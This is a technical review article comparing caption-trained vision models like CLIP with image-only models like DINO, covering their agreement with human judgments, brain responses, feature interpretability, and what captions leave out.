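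With enough data, DINO's successor DINOv2 hardly needs these alterations. *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning* (Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues, 2024) reports state-of-the-art results for DINOv2 trained with cropping as the only augmentation. This weakens the suspicion that DINO gets its useful categories mainly from its designers' idea of style. Cropping is also a design choice, but a less specific one, which favors whatever the parts of a photograph have in common. Small crops are especially useful because they link a part to the whole. Caron and colleagues' DINO reached 72.5% on ImageNet with two large crops alone and 76.1% with ten small ones added.

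DINO can group images in ways that come close to named categories. In Caron and colleagues' tests, a small DINO model could classify 78.3% of ImageNet pictures correctly using only the labels of their nearest neighbors. DINO never received the category names during training, but the model trained on ImageNet pictures, which people had chosen using those names.

### The same images with and without captions

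The original CLIP and DINO models differ in the amount of training data as well as in their losses. CLIP processed 12.8 billion images during training, counting repetitions, and DINO processed 384 million. *Data or Language Supervision* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removed this difference by training both methods from scratch on the same 10 million images from DataComp, a collection of captioned web images. Both models used the ViT-B/16 architecture and trained for 20 epochs (passes through the data) with the same optimizer and learning rate. Only CLIP received the captions. The table compares the linear-probe accuracy of these models, in percent, with that of the originals.

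| Test | CLIP, same data | DINO, same data | Original CLIP | Original DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.8 | 66.4 | 79.5 | 76.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (ten broad classes) | 90.7 | 92.1 | 93.4 | 93.5 |
| Stanford Cars | 74.7 | 54.1 | 80.8 | 61.2 |
| CUB (bird species) | 52.3 | 43.0 | 74.9 | 71.0 |
| Flowers | 78.7 | 80.7 | 89.7 | 83.2 |

The original CLIP's lead over DINO on ImageNet disappears when the two are trained on equal data, so it probably came from the amount of data. Its lead on cars stays at about 20 points, and its lead on birds grows. Liu and colleagues conclude that captions help with fine-grained categories. Flowers are an exception, since DINO leads there by 2 points. CLIP may do worse on flowers because web captions name a car's model more often than a flower's species, but only a count of the captions could confirm that.

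Liu and colleagues then searched the training images for pairs with a similarity score above 0.8 in one model and below 0.5 in the other. In their examples of pairs that scored high only in CLIP, the images show the same kind of object, or the same written words, in different styles. In the pairs that scored high only in DINO, the images share colors or a visual style. DINO was also less affected than CLIP by changes of orientation. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common such disagreements are.

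DINO is more sensitive to color than CLIP, even though DINO's training alters the colors of images and CLIP's standard training only crops them. Captions are the most likely reason CLIP groups objects across colors. People use the same noun for an object whatever its color, and that noun affects CLIP's loss in every image-caption pair.

Two small tests measured how similarly DINO and CLIP each represent different images. For pictures that each contained a different letter or digit, the average similarity was 0.877 in DINO and 0.713 in CLIP, so CLIP separates the characters more clearly. For simple patterns such as grids and dots, DINO's average was lower, at 0.478 compared with CLIP's 0.497. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that DINO responds more to visual structure, but the difference is tiny, and the two models may use different ranges of similarity. The result for letters is more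 convincing because web captions often repeat a title or brand name printed in the picture, so recognizing the letters lowers CLIP's loss.

For a more practical test, they used the LLaVA-1.5 system to connect each encoder to a language model, Vicuna-7B, and trained each combination to answer questions about images. The multiple-choice questions came from 20 datasets, and the scores are the percentage answered correctly. They repeated the comparison with a second language model, Qwen2-7B.

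| Type of question | CLIP + Vicuna | DINO + Vicuna | CLIP + Qwen2 | DINO + Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 46.2 | 46.2 | 57.9 | 54.0 |
| Reasoning | 41.2 | 41.5 | 47.7 | 47.6 |
| Documents and charts | 33.2 | 33.1 | 40.6 | 39.9 |
| Reading text in images | 47.5 | 40.0 | 51.4 | 47.6 |
| Average | 41.4 | 40.7 | 49.7 | 47.7 |

With Vicuna as the language model, CLIP has a clear advantage only at reading text. With Qwen2, that advantage is about half as large, and CLIP has a similar one on general questions. Some of the difference therefore depends on how well the language model uses the encoder's vectors. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) also found that linear probes predict this kind of performance only moderately, with a rank correlation between 0.48 and 0.59 across 70 encoders, depending on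 the language model. So equal scores on ImageNet are weak evidence that two encoders preserve the same information.

Changing the form of language supervision made little difference. Liu and colleagues replaced CLIP's softmax with the loss from SigLIP, a variant trained to classify each image-caption pair separately as a match or a mismatch. The average score with Vicuna was 40.8, compared with 41.4 for standard CLIP. With a frozen, pretrained language model as the text encoder, it was 40.5. These changes are about as large as the difference between CLIP and DINO, so an average over 20 datasets may be too coarse to show what captions contribute. The mug example also gives a reason to expect little change. Under SigLIP's loss, the white mug and the caption "a mug" are labeled a match once and a mismatch once, so the best possible probability is still one half and the lowest possible loss is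 still log 2. A better text encoder also can't add a color that the caption doesn't mention.

### Captions through a language model

Radford and colleagues first tried to train CLIP by predicting each caption word by word. Their text model used twice as much computation as the image encoder, yet the system learned to recognize ImageNet classes three times more slowly than one that only predicted which words the caption contained. They chose to train CLIP to match images with captions because this was four times more efficient than predicting which words the caption contained.

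Word-by-word prediction has since become practical. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes MiMo-ViT, a vision encoder with 681 million parameters that learned this way from scratch. The encoder turns parts of an image into vectors, and a small pretrained language model receives them along with the text. The loss is the usual one for language models,

L = −Σₜ log P(wₜ | image, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁),

where wₜ is the text token at position t. The error in each prediction passes backward through the language model and adjusts the encoder. Xiaomi also keeps training the language model during this stage, on the grounds that this gives the encoder stable and meaningful corrections. MiMo-ViT processed more than 4 trillion image tokens in this way, without any contrastive loss.

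When a blue mug and a white mug both have the caption "a mug", this loss rewards representing color no more than CLIP's does. But the text can include much more than a caption. If it is "The mug is blue" for half of the mugs and "The mug is white" for the other half, the average loss on the last word is at least log 2 when the encoder ignores color, but can be close to 0 when the encoder represents it. After this stage, Xiaomi trains the encoder jointly with the full model on captions, text recognition, locating objects, screenshots, conversations, video and visual coding. Code for a web page has to specify colors and positions that a caption would leave out.

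The words before a token also affect how much the encoder learns from it. After "she poured the coffee into her", a language model can guess "mug" or "cup" without the image, so the encoder learns little from that token. In *Semantic Head Specialization Guides Hybrid ViT Attention for Multimodal LLMs*, a study of the attention design that MiMo-ViT uses, He, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained their encoders with a language model of only 0.5 billion parameters. They argue that a strong language model can compensate for a poor encoder, while a weak one forces the encoder to learn more. This is plausible, but they used the same language model in every training run, so the runs don't test it.

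### Which distinctions should survive

Based on the losses alone, a model trained with captions should preserve the distinctions that captions make, even between things that look alike, such as a mug and a cup. Its loss does not reward preserving other distinctions. A model trained on images alone should preserve whatever stays the same across crops and other augmentations of a photograph, whether or not a word for it exists. Neither loss uses human judgments of similarity, so captions should bring a model closer to people only where those judgments match the distinctions captions make.

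It is harder to predict from the losses which distinctions a model will lose. For example, the label "dog" doesn't specify which pixels belong to the dog. Caron and colleagues compared the regions that a network attends to with the true outlines of objects. The overlap was 45.9% for DINO, 27.3% for the same architecture trained on class labels, and 22.0% for an untrained network. The labels provided little training signal for outlines, and the network trained on them represented outlines only slightly better than the untrained one. A study by He and colleagues instead measured how strongly parts of a network attend to either objects or the background, where 0.5 means no separation. SigLIP 2, which learned partly from captions, scored 0.638, about the same as DINOv2 at 0.626 and DINOv3 at 0.642.

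## Are vision models trained with language closer to human judgments and human brains?

On most measures, vision models trained with captions or class labels match people somewhat better than models trained on images alone. But the language-trained models were often also trained on more images or different ones. The few comparisons that keep the images the same have produced conflicting results on how much of the advantage comes from language.

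### Matching 1,854 objects

Takahashi and colleagues compared human similarity judgments for the 1,854 THINGS objects with 27 networks. Eight were CLIP models, six had learned from class labels, five from images alone, five from images first and labels afterwards, and three were untrained. Ordinary RSA barely separated the trained groups, with correlations with human judgments of about 0.5 for CLIP models and about 0.4 for label-trained models and most self-supervised ones.

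Unsupervised matching gave much larger differences. For three CLIP models, the algorithm matched about 20% of the objects to themselves, whereas random pairing would match about one of the 1,854 objects. Some label-trained models reached about 10%, and no self-supervised model did better than chance. When the algorithm paired an object wrongly in a successful CLIP model, it usually chose a related object.

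However, most of the other language-trained models also scored at chance. The search may have missed the best pairing for them, so Takahashi and colleagues also report the highest matching rate among its 500 runs. On this measure, most language-trained models reached about 10%, while the best self-supervised model reached 1.46%, or 27 objects. This measure is more lenient because it uses the correct answers to choose the best run. A high score shows that a partly correct pairing fits reasonably well, but not that it fits best.

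The self-supervised models did little better at matching objects to the right one of 20 broad categories, such as animals, vehicles and tools. With the best-fitting pairing, the leading CLIP models got about 50% right and the self-supervised models about 15%, which is chance. But when Takahashi and colleagues clustered each model's vectors, the clusters of most self-supervised models corresponded to the human categories about as well as those of label-trained models. These results are compatible because a network can put animals in one cluster and vehicles in another, yet place the clusters at different distances from each other than people do. The matching algorithm then can't pair the clusters correctly.

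The CLIP models were trained on at least 12 million captioned images, while four of the five self-supervised models were trained only on ImageNet's 1.28 million. The fifth, SEER, was trained on about a billion Instagram images and still reached no more than 1.46%, so a large number of images isn't enough by itself. None of the models came from the DINO family, so the results don't show how the best current self-supervised models would do.

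One comparison within the study avoids the problem of unequal data. SimCLR is a self-supervised method that trains a network to recognize two altered versions of the same image among versions of other images. Two SimCLR networks scored at chance after training on ImageNet pictures, but about 10% after further training on the labels of those pictures. The architecture and the images were the same, so the labels are the likely cause of the difference. The network receives each label only as a number that marks certain pictures as belonging together, so the labels added a human sorting of the pictures, which people had based on words.

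### Data and objective matter more than size

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested dozens of networks on the odd-one-out task. A network's accuracy on ImageNet hardly predicted its agreement with people (correlation 0.10). The researchers also built triplets with two pictures from one broad class and a third from another, so that the class determined the right answer. On these triplets, the correlation with ImageNet accuracy was 0.70. Better classifiers were therefore better at sorting pictures by class, but not at predicting which picture people would pick. The training data and the loss function affected agreement with people, while the number of parameters and the architecture made almost no difference.

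The table shows selected results, in percent. The last column gives the score after fitting a linear map to human choices. Guessing would score 33.3, and the noise ceiling is 67.2.

| Network | Training | Unmodified | After fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet with labels | 50.5 | 53.8 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet with labels | 50.9 | 56.0 |
| ResNet-50, SimCLR | ImageNet without labels | 47.3 | 56.4 |
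| ResNet-50, Barlow Twins | ImageNet without labels | 42.4 | 50.5 |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | 400 million captioned images | 46.7 | 60.6 |
| ViT-G/14 | About 3 billion labeled images | 53.9 | 61.2 |

Before fitting, CLIP agreed with people less than AlexNet did, even though AlexNet is far worse at classifying ImageNet pictures. This may be because CLIP's loss never compares two images directly. CLIP's vectors can contain the distinctions people make without weighting them as people do. But CLIP made almost no errors on the triplets where people's choices were most consistent, while self-supervised models and models trained on ImageNet labels got 10% to 30% of them wrong. CLIP's low overall score must therefore come mostly from triplets where people's choices were less consistent.

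After fitting, CLIP was about 4 points ahead of SimCLR. The large ViT-G/14, trained with roughly 30,000 class labels instead of captions, did as well as CLIP, so full sentences aren't necessary for this level of agreement. But no network in the comparison learned without words from as many images as these two, so the result can't separate the effect of language from the effect of the amount of data.

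The two versions of ResNet-50, one trained with labels and one without, isolate the effect of labels because they share an architecture and a set of images. Labels raised the unmodified score by 3.6 points, but after fitting, the network trained without labels was ahead by 0.4 points. Labels apparently changed how much weight the network gave to each distinction, not which distinctions it could represent. Part of the 3.6-point difference may also come from the scoring. Muttenthaler and colleagues could use label-trained networks' scores for the 1,000 named classes, but SimCLR, the version trained without labels, has no class scores. In networks trained with the standard classification loss, these scores consistently agreed with people better than the layer before them did.

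The choice of self-supervised loss mattered more than the labels. After fitting, SimCLR was 5.9 points ahead of Barlow Twins, which also learns from altered versions of the same image but doesn't contrast them with other images. A single network is therefore a poor representative of training without language.

The advantage of captions also depends on the concept. Muttenthaler and colleagues sorted the triplets by the dimension that best explained people's choices. Before fitting, caption-trained models did well on an animal dimension but were among the worst on vehicles. After fitting, the caption-trained models and ViT-G/14 were far ahead of the others on sports equipment. Captions could connect a ball and a racket, which look different, by mentioning the game they are both used in, but this is only a guess about the cause.

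Before fitting, caption-trained models with higher ImageNet accuracy agreed less with people. Takahashi and colleagues' results look similar. Their three best CLIP models were trained on a collection of 12 million image-caption pairs and on the medium and large subsets of DataComp, not on its largest subset. CLIP's agreement with people may therefore peak early in training and then decline, but these models differ in more than the amount of training. Measuring one model repeatedly during a single training run would be a better test.

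Networks trained on ImageNet also rely more on texture and less on shape than people do, according to research that Muttenthaler and colleagues cite. Given a picture with the outline of a mug and the surface of tree bark, a person would probably see a mug. Altered training images, larger datasets, and training on images designed to fool the network all reduce the reliance on texture. None of these requires captions, so a preference for shape is weak evidence that a network learned from language. Muttenthaler and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Jagadeesh and Gardner, in which neither networks nor recorded brain activity separated natural images from scrambled versions. A network can evidently resemble visual cortex in ways that don't make its judgments resemble people's.

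### Responses in visual cortex

In *Language modulates vision*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared three ResNet-50 networks to activity in the ventral occipitotemporal cortex, a region involved in recognizing objects. One network was CLIP's image encoder, one learned from class labels, and one, MoCo, learned from images alone with a contrastive loss similar to SimCLR's.

The brain recordings came from four groups of people. In the first, 26 hearing people named 95 pictured objects aloud. In the second, 32 people who had been deaf since early life named the same objects in sign language. In the third, 33 people looked at gray pictures of 14 fruits and vegetables and judged whether each is normally red. The fourth group was the three people in the THINGS dataset, from which Chen and colleagues used recordings for 720 objects.

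The networks' similarity tables correlated with each other at 0.43 to 0.63, so much of what one network explained about the brain, the others explained too. To isolate the contribution of one network, Chen and colleagues used partial correlation. For networks x and z and brain responses y, it is

r(x, y | z) = (rₓᵧ − rₓ_z rᵧ_z) / √[(1 − rₓ_z²)(1 − rᵧ_z²)].

Suppose CLIP correlates with the brain at 0.30, MoCo at 0.25, and the two networks with each other at 0.60. CLIP's partial correlation with the brain, controlling for MoCo, is then 0.19. If CLIP's correlation with the brain were 0.15, the partial correlation would be 0, because CLIP's overlap with MoCo would account for all of that correlation.

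After Chen and colleagues removed what the other two networks explained, CLIP still explained some of the brain activity in all four datasets. The label-trained network explained activity that MoCo didn't in all but the fruit task. CLIP's contribution was larger in the left hemisphere, where most people's language network lies. On a scale from −1 (entirely right) to 1 (entirely left), its contribution scored 0.64 to 0.68 in the first three groups and 0.45 to 0.60 in the three THINGS volunteers. The contribution of class labels scored close to 0 in the first three groups. Deaf signers and hearing speakers showed similar effects in the regions where CLIP contributed most, so the result doesn't depend on spoken language.

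CLIP was trained on far more images than most such networks, so its better fit could be due to the data instead of the captions. But it isn't obvious why more images would improve the fit mainly in the left hemisphere. The difference between the hemispheres is therefore better evidence that language matters than the overall fit is.

Chen and colleagues themselves raise another problem, which is that language describes relations that also exist outside it. For example, the words "hammer" and "hand" occur together in sentences, and people also hold hammers in their hands. They cite work in which models trained only on text predicted activity in the visual cortex of humans and macaques about as well as vision models did. Macaques have no human language, so this result can't mean that language shaped their visual cortex. CLIP might likewise fit the human brain because it captures relations that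 people could learn without words.

### What strokes reveal about cause

Chen and colleagues tested whether CLIP's fit depends on the brain's language system by studying 33 stroke patients whose ventral visual cortex was intact. The patients did the fruit task in the scanner. A separate scan measured how well the nerve fibers between the left visual region and several language areas had survived, based on how water diffuses along them.

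In patients with better-preserved fibers to the left angular gyrus, a region that combines language with sensory information, activity in visual cortex was closer to CLIP's representation (r = 0.41) and further from MoCo's (r = −0.50), after controlling for total lesion size. The corresponding fibers in the right hemisphere, where the angular gyrus is less specialized for language, showed no such relationship (r between −0.12 and 0.12).

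This result provides evidence about cause that the comparison of healthy brains doesn't. Every patient's brain activity was compared with the same copies of CLIP and MoCo, so differences in the networks' training data can't explain why the fit varied from patient to patient. The fit varied with the state of a connection to a language area.

The evidence is limited because strokes don't damage connections at random, they damage other parts of the brain too, and 14 objects give only 91 pairs to compare. Chen and colleagues examined connections to six language areas and found the pattern for just one, although they caution against reading much into the other five. They also can't tell whether the language system sends signals to visual cortex while a person looks at a picture, or whether visual cortex reorganized in the roughly three months after the stroke.

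The lesion results suggest that connections with language areas make human visual cortex more like a caption-trained network such as CLIP. They don't show whether captions made CLIP more like people. Testing that requires changing the network's training.

### Comparisons on the same images

As Chen and colleagues describe it, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared a CLIP-style model with a self-supervised model trained on the same image collection, YFCC15M. CLIP's advantage in predicting visual cortex activity shrank, and remained mainly in areas of both hemispheres that respond to bodies and faces. This might be because captions often describe what people are doing. But Chen and colleagues found a left-sided effect, so the two studies may have measured different influences of language.

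Takahashi and colleagues cite a large comparison by Conwell and colleagues (2024), in which networks trained with very different objectives were similarly close to human visual representations. This fits the RSA results for THINGS, where the groups also differed little. Both studies used RSA, which can miss differences in fine detail.

*Revealing Vision-Language Integration in the Brain with Multimodal Networks* (2024) compared several models trained on both images and text. SLIP-CLIP and SLIP-Combo had fewer parameters than ALBEF, BLIP and Flava, whose architectures combine the two kinds of input more closely, but predicted brain activity better. Language supervision can't explain this difference because all of these models had it. The study lists training data and network design as possible causes.

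The comparisons of training with and without language differ in what they hold constant.

| Comparison | Held constant | Not held constant | Difference with language |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP and self-supervised models (Takahashi and colleagues) | Test objects | Images, architecture | About 20% matched in the best CLIP models, chance without language |
| SimCLR before and after label training (Takahashi and colleagues) | Images, architecture | Amount of training | From chance to about 10% matched in two networks |
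| ResNet-50 with labels and with SimCLR (Muttenthaler and colleagues) | Images, architecture | Layer used for scoring | +3.6 points unmodified, −0.4 after fitting |
| CLIP, labels and MoCo (Chen and colleagues) | Architecture | Training data | Separate contribution from CLIP in four datasets |
| CLIP-style and self-supervised model (Wang and colleagues) | Images | Training objective beyond the captions | Smaller advantage, mainly for bodies and faces |

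The matched comparisons on ImageNet indicate that language mostly changes the arrangement of a network's representation. Labels improved the match with human choices when the researchers used the network's own similarities, but made no difference when they reweighted its distinctions to fit those choices. However, both comparisons used class labels and ImageNet, whose pictures people had collected by name. A more direct test of captions would apply the odd-one-out task to the CLIP and DINO models that Liu and colleagues trained on the same web images.

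### Can people understand the features?

A network's individual features may not make sense to people, even if its similarities between objects match theirs. Suppose a network has one feature for handles and one for ceramic. A mug has the values (1, 1), a ceramic bowl (0, 1) and a wicker basket with a handle (1, 0). The inner product is 1 for the mug and the bowl, 1 for the mug and the basket, and 0 for the bowl and the basket. If we replace the features with (handle + ceramic)/√2 and (handle − ceramic)/√2, the mug becomes (1.41, 0), the bowl (0.71, −0.71) and the basket (0.71, 0.71), but all three inner products stay the same. Every measure based on similarity gives both versions the same score, but few people could name the new features.

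In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested features that they extracted from six vision transformers with sparse autoencoders. Two of the transformers were trained with class labels, two with captions (CLIP and SigLIP) and two on images alone (DINOv2 and DINOv3). For each of 559 ImageNet pictures, they selected the three features that most influenced a classifier built on the network.

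Participants saw nine pictures that strongly activated a feature, with heatmaps of where it was active, and an artificial picture designed to activate it. Some then clicked on the place in a new picture where they expected the feature to be active, and others described the feature in a short sentence. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

The score for a click depends on how active the feature is at that point compared with the rest of the picture. If p is the share of the picture with lower activity, and m is the corresponding share for the average activity, the score is

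s = 0.5 p/m if p < m, and s = 0.5 + 0.5 (p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise.

A click at a point of average activity scores 0.5, which counts as chance. If the average activity is 0.70 and the participant clicks where activity is 0.85, the score is 0.75. Earlier tests asked people which of two pictures activated a feature, and Colin and colleagues showed that people could partly answer by elimination. Even when the example pictures gave almost no information about the feature, participants chose correctly 60.0% of the time for one network and 53.6% for another.

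The table gives the median scores, with clicks on a scale from 0 to 100. Description fit is the similarity between a participant's sentence and the relevant parts of the pictures, measured with a separate copy of CLIP; chance is 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's sentences about the same feature.

| Network | Training | Clicks | Description fit | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
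| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| CLIP | Captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 |

Training on captions made little difference to whether people could locate a model's features. CLIP scored the same as DINOv3, and SigLIP scored about the same as DINOv2. All four scored lower than ViT-B, the label-trained network of the same size. People also judged their own understanding poorly. They were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features, which had the lowest scores for clicks and agreement.

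Colin and colleagues suggest that the newer networks may owe some of their ability to "superhuman" features that people can't readily understand. The evidence is thin, because none of the three measures of understanding correlated significantly with performance on classification or on two tests of dividing a picture into objects and regions. A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that the test probably favors networks trained to recognize named classes. The autoencoders learned from ImageNet pictures, and the test used the features that mattered most for ImageNet classes.

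The size of the gap is also uncertain. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks using a different heatmap method, ViT-B's lead over CLIP fell from 6.3 points to 1.6, and CLIP and DINOv3 moved ahead of ViT-S. Instability in the autoencoders was a smaller problem. Only about half of CLIP's features reappeared in a second autoencoder, but leaving out the unstable features changed no network's score by more than 3.3 points.

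Networks with more human-like similarity judgments also tended to have more understandable features. Across the six networks, agreement with people on THINGS correlated with the scores for clicks (0.84), description fit (0.85) and agreement between descriptions (0.85). Agreement on finer distinctions, such as how similar two species of butterfly are, did not correlate significantly with any of these scores. Clicks and description fit correlated most strongly with how concentrated a feature's activity was in one part of the picture (0.91 and 0.99). With only six networks, these properties are hard to separate, and none of the correlations establishes a cause.

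### Training on human judgments

Researchers can also train models directly to agree with people. In the odd-one-out results, fitting a linear map to human choices raised CLIP's score by 13.9 points, far more than the 4 points that separated CLIP from SimCLR after fitting. But a map fitted only to these choices may distort distinctions they don't cover. The choices mostly show how people compare different kinds of things, such as dogs and cars, rather than two photographs of dogs.

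*Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) describes a method by Muttenthaler and colleagues that addresses this. The method trains the map to predict human choices, while a second, contrastive objective keeps images close to their neighbors in the original representation. The new representation matched human judgments more closely and performed better on various vision tasks. This suggests that the networks' broad arrangement had been limiting their performance, and that the human judgments helped correct it without destroying useful detail.

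The benefit depends on the task and the kind of judgment. Colin and colleagues cite research in which training on human similarity judgments helped networks retrieve related images but could make them worse at classification. They also cite *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025), which found that agreement with humans on broad categories affects performance differently from agreement on fine distinctions. The paper's test triplets range from three pictures of one class to pictures of three different classes, so a network can't score well on all of them just by separating animals from vehicles.

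Colin and colleagues propose training on odd-one-out judgments to make features easier to understand. The handle and ceramic example gives a reason to doubt this would work, because training on similarities alone can't favor the readable pair of features over the mixed one. It would have to be combined with something that acts on the features themselves, such as DINOv3's training objective, which encourages the network to keep information local to each part of the picture.

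## What do captions and text leave out?

A caption gives a vision model only the distinctions its writer chose to make. Someone who photographs a dog next to a sofa can see which is on the left, that there is one dog, and that there is no cat, but will probably write only "a dog and a sofa", or just the dog's name. Because these omissions follow from the way people communicate, the same kinds of fact are missing throughout, and a larger collection of captions doesn't make up for them as it would if they were random.

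### Why people leave out the obvious

In 1975, the philosopher Paul Grice described tacit rules of conversation, which he called maxims. The maxim of quantity is to give as much information as the listener needs and no more, and the maxim of relevance is to keep to what matters for the conversation. Listeners who know bananas assume they are yellow, so people mostly mention a banana's color when it is green. This creates reporting bias, a gap between how often something is true and how often people mention it.

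In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) measured this gap using phrase counts from about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" occurred 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million times. People wrote "was late" 15 times as often as "was on time", and mentioned someone's eyes almost 400 times as often as someone's spleen. Plane crashes came up more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although in the United States in 2006 a crash was about 650 times more likely per mile on a motorcycle than on a plane. Gordon and Van Durme attribute the low counts for breathing and spleens to Grice's maxim of quantity, under which people leave out what others already assume. For the plane crashes, they add that people write about what interests others, however rare it is.

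Text still contains indirect evidence of what it omits. People rarely write that humans have two legs, but "both my legs hurt" presupposes that the speaker does. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break.

Color is a good test of whether language models pick up such evidence. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) report in *The World of an Octopus* that "green banana" is more than four times as frequent as "yellow banana" in Google Books. They asked people to rate how often each of 521 objects comes in each of 11 colors. For objects with one typical color, such as carrots, a color word preceded the noun in 5.6% of its mentions in the books, compared with 20.3% for objects that come in any color, such as cars. The best language model they tested named the right color for 42.9% of the one-color objects, slightly below the 43.9% they got by choosing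 the color that most often precedes the noun in books.

Those models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the result didn't hold for larger ones. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test with OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. After seeing five worked examples, the largest versions got 82.3% and 80.8% of the one-color objects right. Their answers were also closer to people's ratings than to the phrase counts. The larger models may have learned from longer passages, or from words such as "most" that mark a color as typical. More text and larger models evidently made up for this kind of omission.

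### Four things captions rarely mention

Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, argue that scale doesn't make up for what captions leave out. They exclude color because a vision-language model can learn "black" from shoes and apply it to horses. A word like "before" transfers less easily, because a picture taken before a game looks nothing like one taken before an exam.

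They use Grice's maxims to predict four omissions:

- **Spatial relations.** "A cat left of a dog" gives one animal undue importance, and doesn't make clear whether "left" is from the viewer's side or the dog's. "A cat and a dog" avoids both problems. People do mention a relation when one object is a natural reference point, as in "a poster above a bed".
- **Counts.** "Six cats" takes more effort than "a group of cats", and few readers need the exact number.
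- **Negation.** Nobody writes "there are no parrots" under a picture of a dog and a cat unless someone was expecting parrots.
- **Time.** Under a picture of a boy throwing a ball, "afterwards the ball will fall" is too obvious to write, and less obvious predictions lack evidence.

To check these predictions, Kamath and colleagues searched four sets of training text for keywords such as "left of", "under", "three", "not" and "before". They then read 100 matches for each kind of information in each set, because keywords also match phrases like "jeans under $25", which aren't about space. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, was trained on LAION-2B, a set of about 2 billion web images with the text that websites attached to them. Paid workers wrote the captions for COCO. Molmo, like LLaVA-1.5, connects a vision encoder to a language model. The table gives the estimated percentage of texts that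 contain each kind of information.

| Training text | Spatial | Counting | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| COCO | 3.7 | 10.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 4.7 | 6.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Molmo | 2.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 | 0.3 |

By comparison, the word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of LAION captions. The search covered only a few spatial phrases and left out others such as "behind" and "next to", so the spatial column underestimates spatial language. *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites a separate estimate that at most 0.7% of training captions contain negation.

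These percentages are low, but 0.1% of 2 billion is about 2 million captions. A person could learn "left of" from far fewer, so rarity alone doesn't explain why a model would fail to learn it.

### How models score on the missing facts

Kamath and colleagues adapted one multiple-choice test for each omission. The spatial test, from the What's Up benchmark, has 412 photographs of two household objects, with one on, under, left of or right of the other. The counting test has 507 pictures of 2 to 10 objects. For negation, the model has to choose the one true caption of the form "a photo of an apple that is not green" from four options. In the time test, the model has to decide whether a picture shows the moment before or after an event. The table gives scores in percent for some of the models.

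| Model | Spatial | Counting | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, smallest | 30.6 | 43.4 | 11.5 | 58.5 |
| OpenCLIP, largest | 28.4 | 59.0 | 12.7 | 52.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 61.7 | 48.9 | 28.4 | 74.5 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6 | 83.8 | 41.3 | 80.5 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 98.3 | 85.8 | 56.1 | 84.0 |
| OpenAI o1 | 97.6 | 88.2 | 64.7 | 97.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.4 | 92.3 | 42.0 | 83.5 |
| Chance | 25.0 | 11.1 | 25.0 | 50.0 |

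Pairs of human experts got everything right. The commercial models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. OpenCLIP scores near chance on space and time and well below chance on negation. A model that ignored the word "not" would also score below chance on negation, because three of the four options name attributes the object really has, and it would pick one of those.

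Across models, training text is only weakly related to test scores. Molmo's training text contains less spatial language than LLaVA's, yet Molmo scores 26 points higher on the spatial test. Kamath and colleagues mention that Molmo also learned from the coordinates of objects in pictures, which the keyword search doesn't count.

The evidence on scale comes from 32 OpenCLIP models trained on between 80 million and 2 billion image-text pairs. As the models and their training grew, errors on ImageNet fell steeply, but errors on negation fell only slightly, and errors on the spatial and time tests didn't fall. Counting improved, but at that rate, reaching human performance would take several orders of magnitude more computation. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that these trends could change at much larger scales.

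Captions from other languages didn't help overall either. A small OpenCLIP model whose training data included translated captions did worse than the English-only model on three tests and 4 points better on negation. Kamath and colleagues conclude that speakers of all languages omit these facts. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one small model, and because the largest drop, 20 points, was in counting, where the test pictures came from the English-captioned data used to train the English-only model.

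### Following "left of" through the loss

CLIP's loss helps explain why adding more captions of the same kind makes so little difference. Suppose a batch contains two photographs captioned "a dog and a sofa", one with the dog to the left of the sofa and one with the dog to the right. If pⱼₖ is the probability the model assigns to pairing image j with caption k, training raises the similarity of a correct pair in proportion to 1 − pⱼₖ and lowers that of an incorrect pair in proportion to pⱼₖ.

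If we ignore the rest of the batch, a model that can't tell the arrangements apart gives every pairing a probability of one half. The first photograph's own caption pulls it closer with a force of one half, and the second photograph's caption pushes it away with equal force. The captions are identical, so they have the same vector, and the pull and the push cancel. The same happens to the second photograph, so no gradient remains that could separate the two arrangements.

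If the first caption is "a dog left of a sofa" instead, the forces no longer cancel, and training moves the photographs apart along the difference between the two caption vectors. But learning this distinction barely lowers the average loss. When the batch contains both arrangements, a model that can't tell them apart has a loss of log 2 = 0.69 on this caption, and a model that can has a loss close to 0. In LAION, about one caption in 1,000 contains such a relation. Even if every one of those captions shared a batch with a photograph of the reverse arrangement, the average reduction per caption would be 0.0007, compared with a loss of 10.4 at the start of training. Most batches contain no such photograph, so the words "dog" and "sofa" are enough to find the right image. A larger collection with the same proportion of spatial captions wouldn't change this average.

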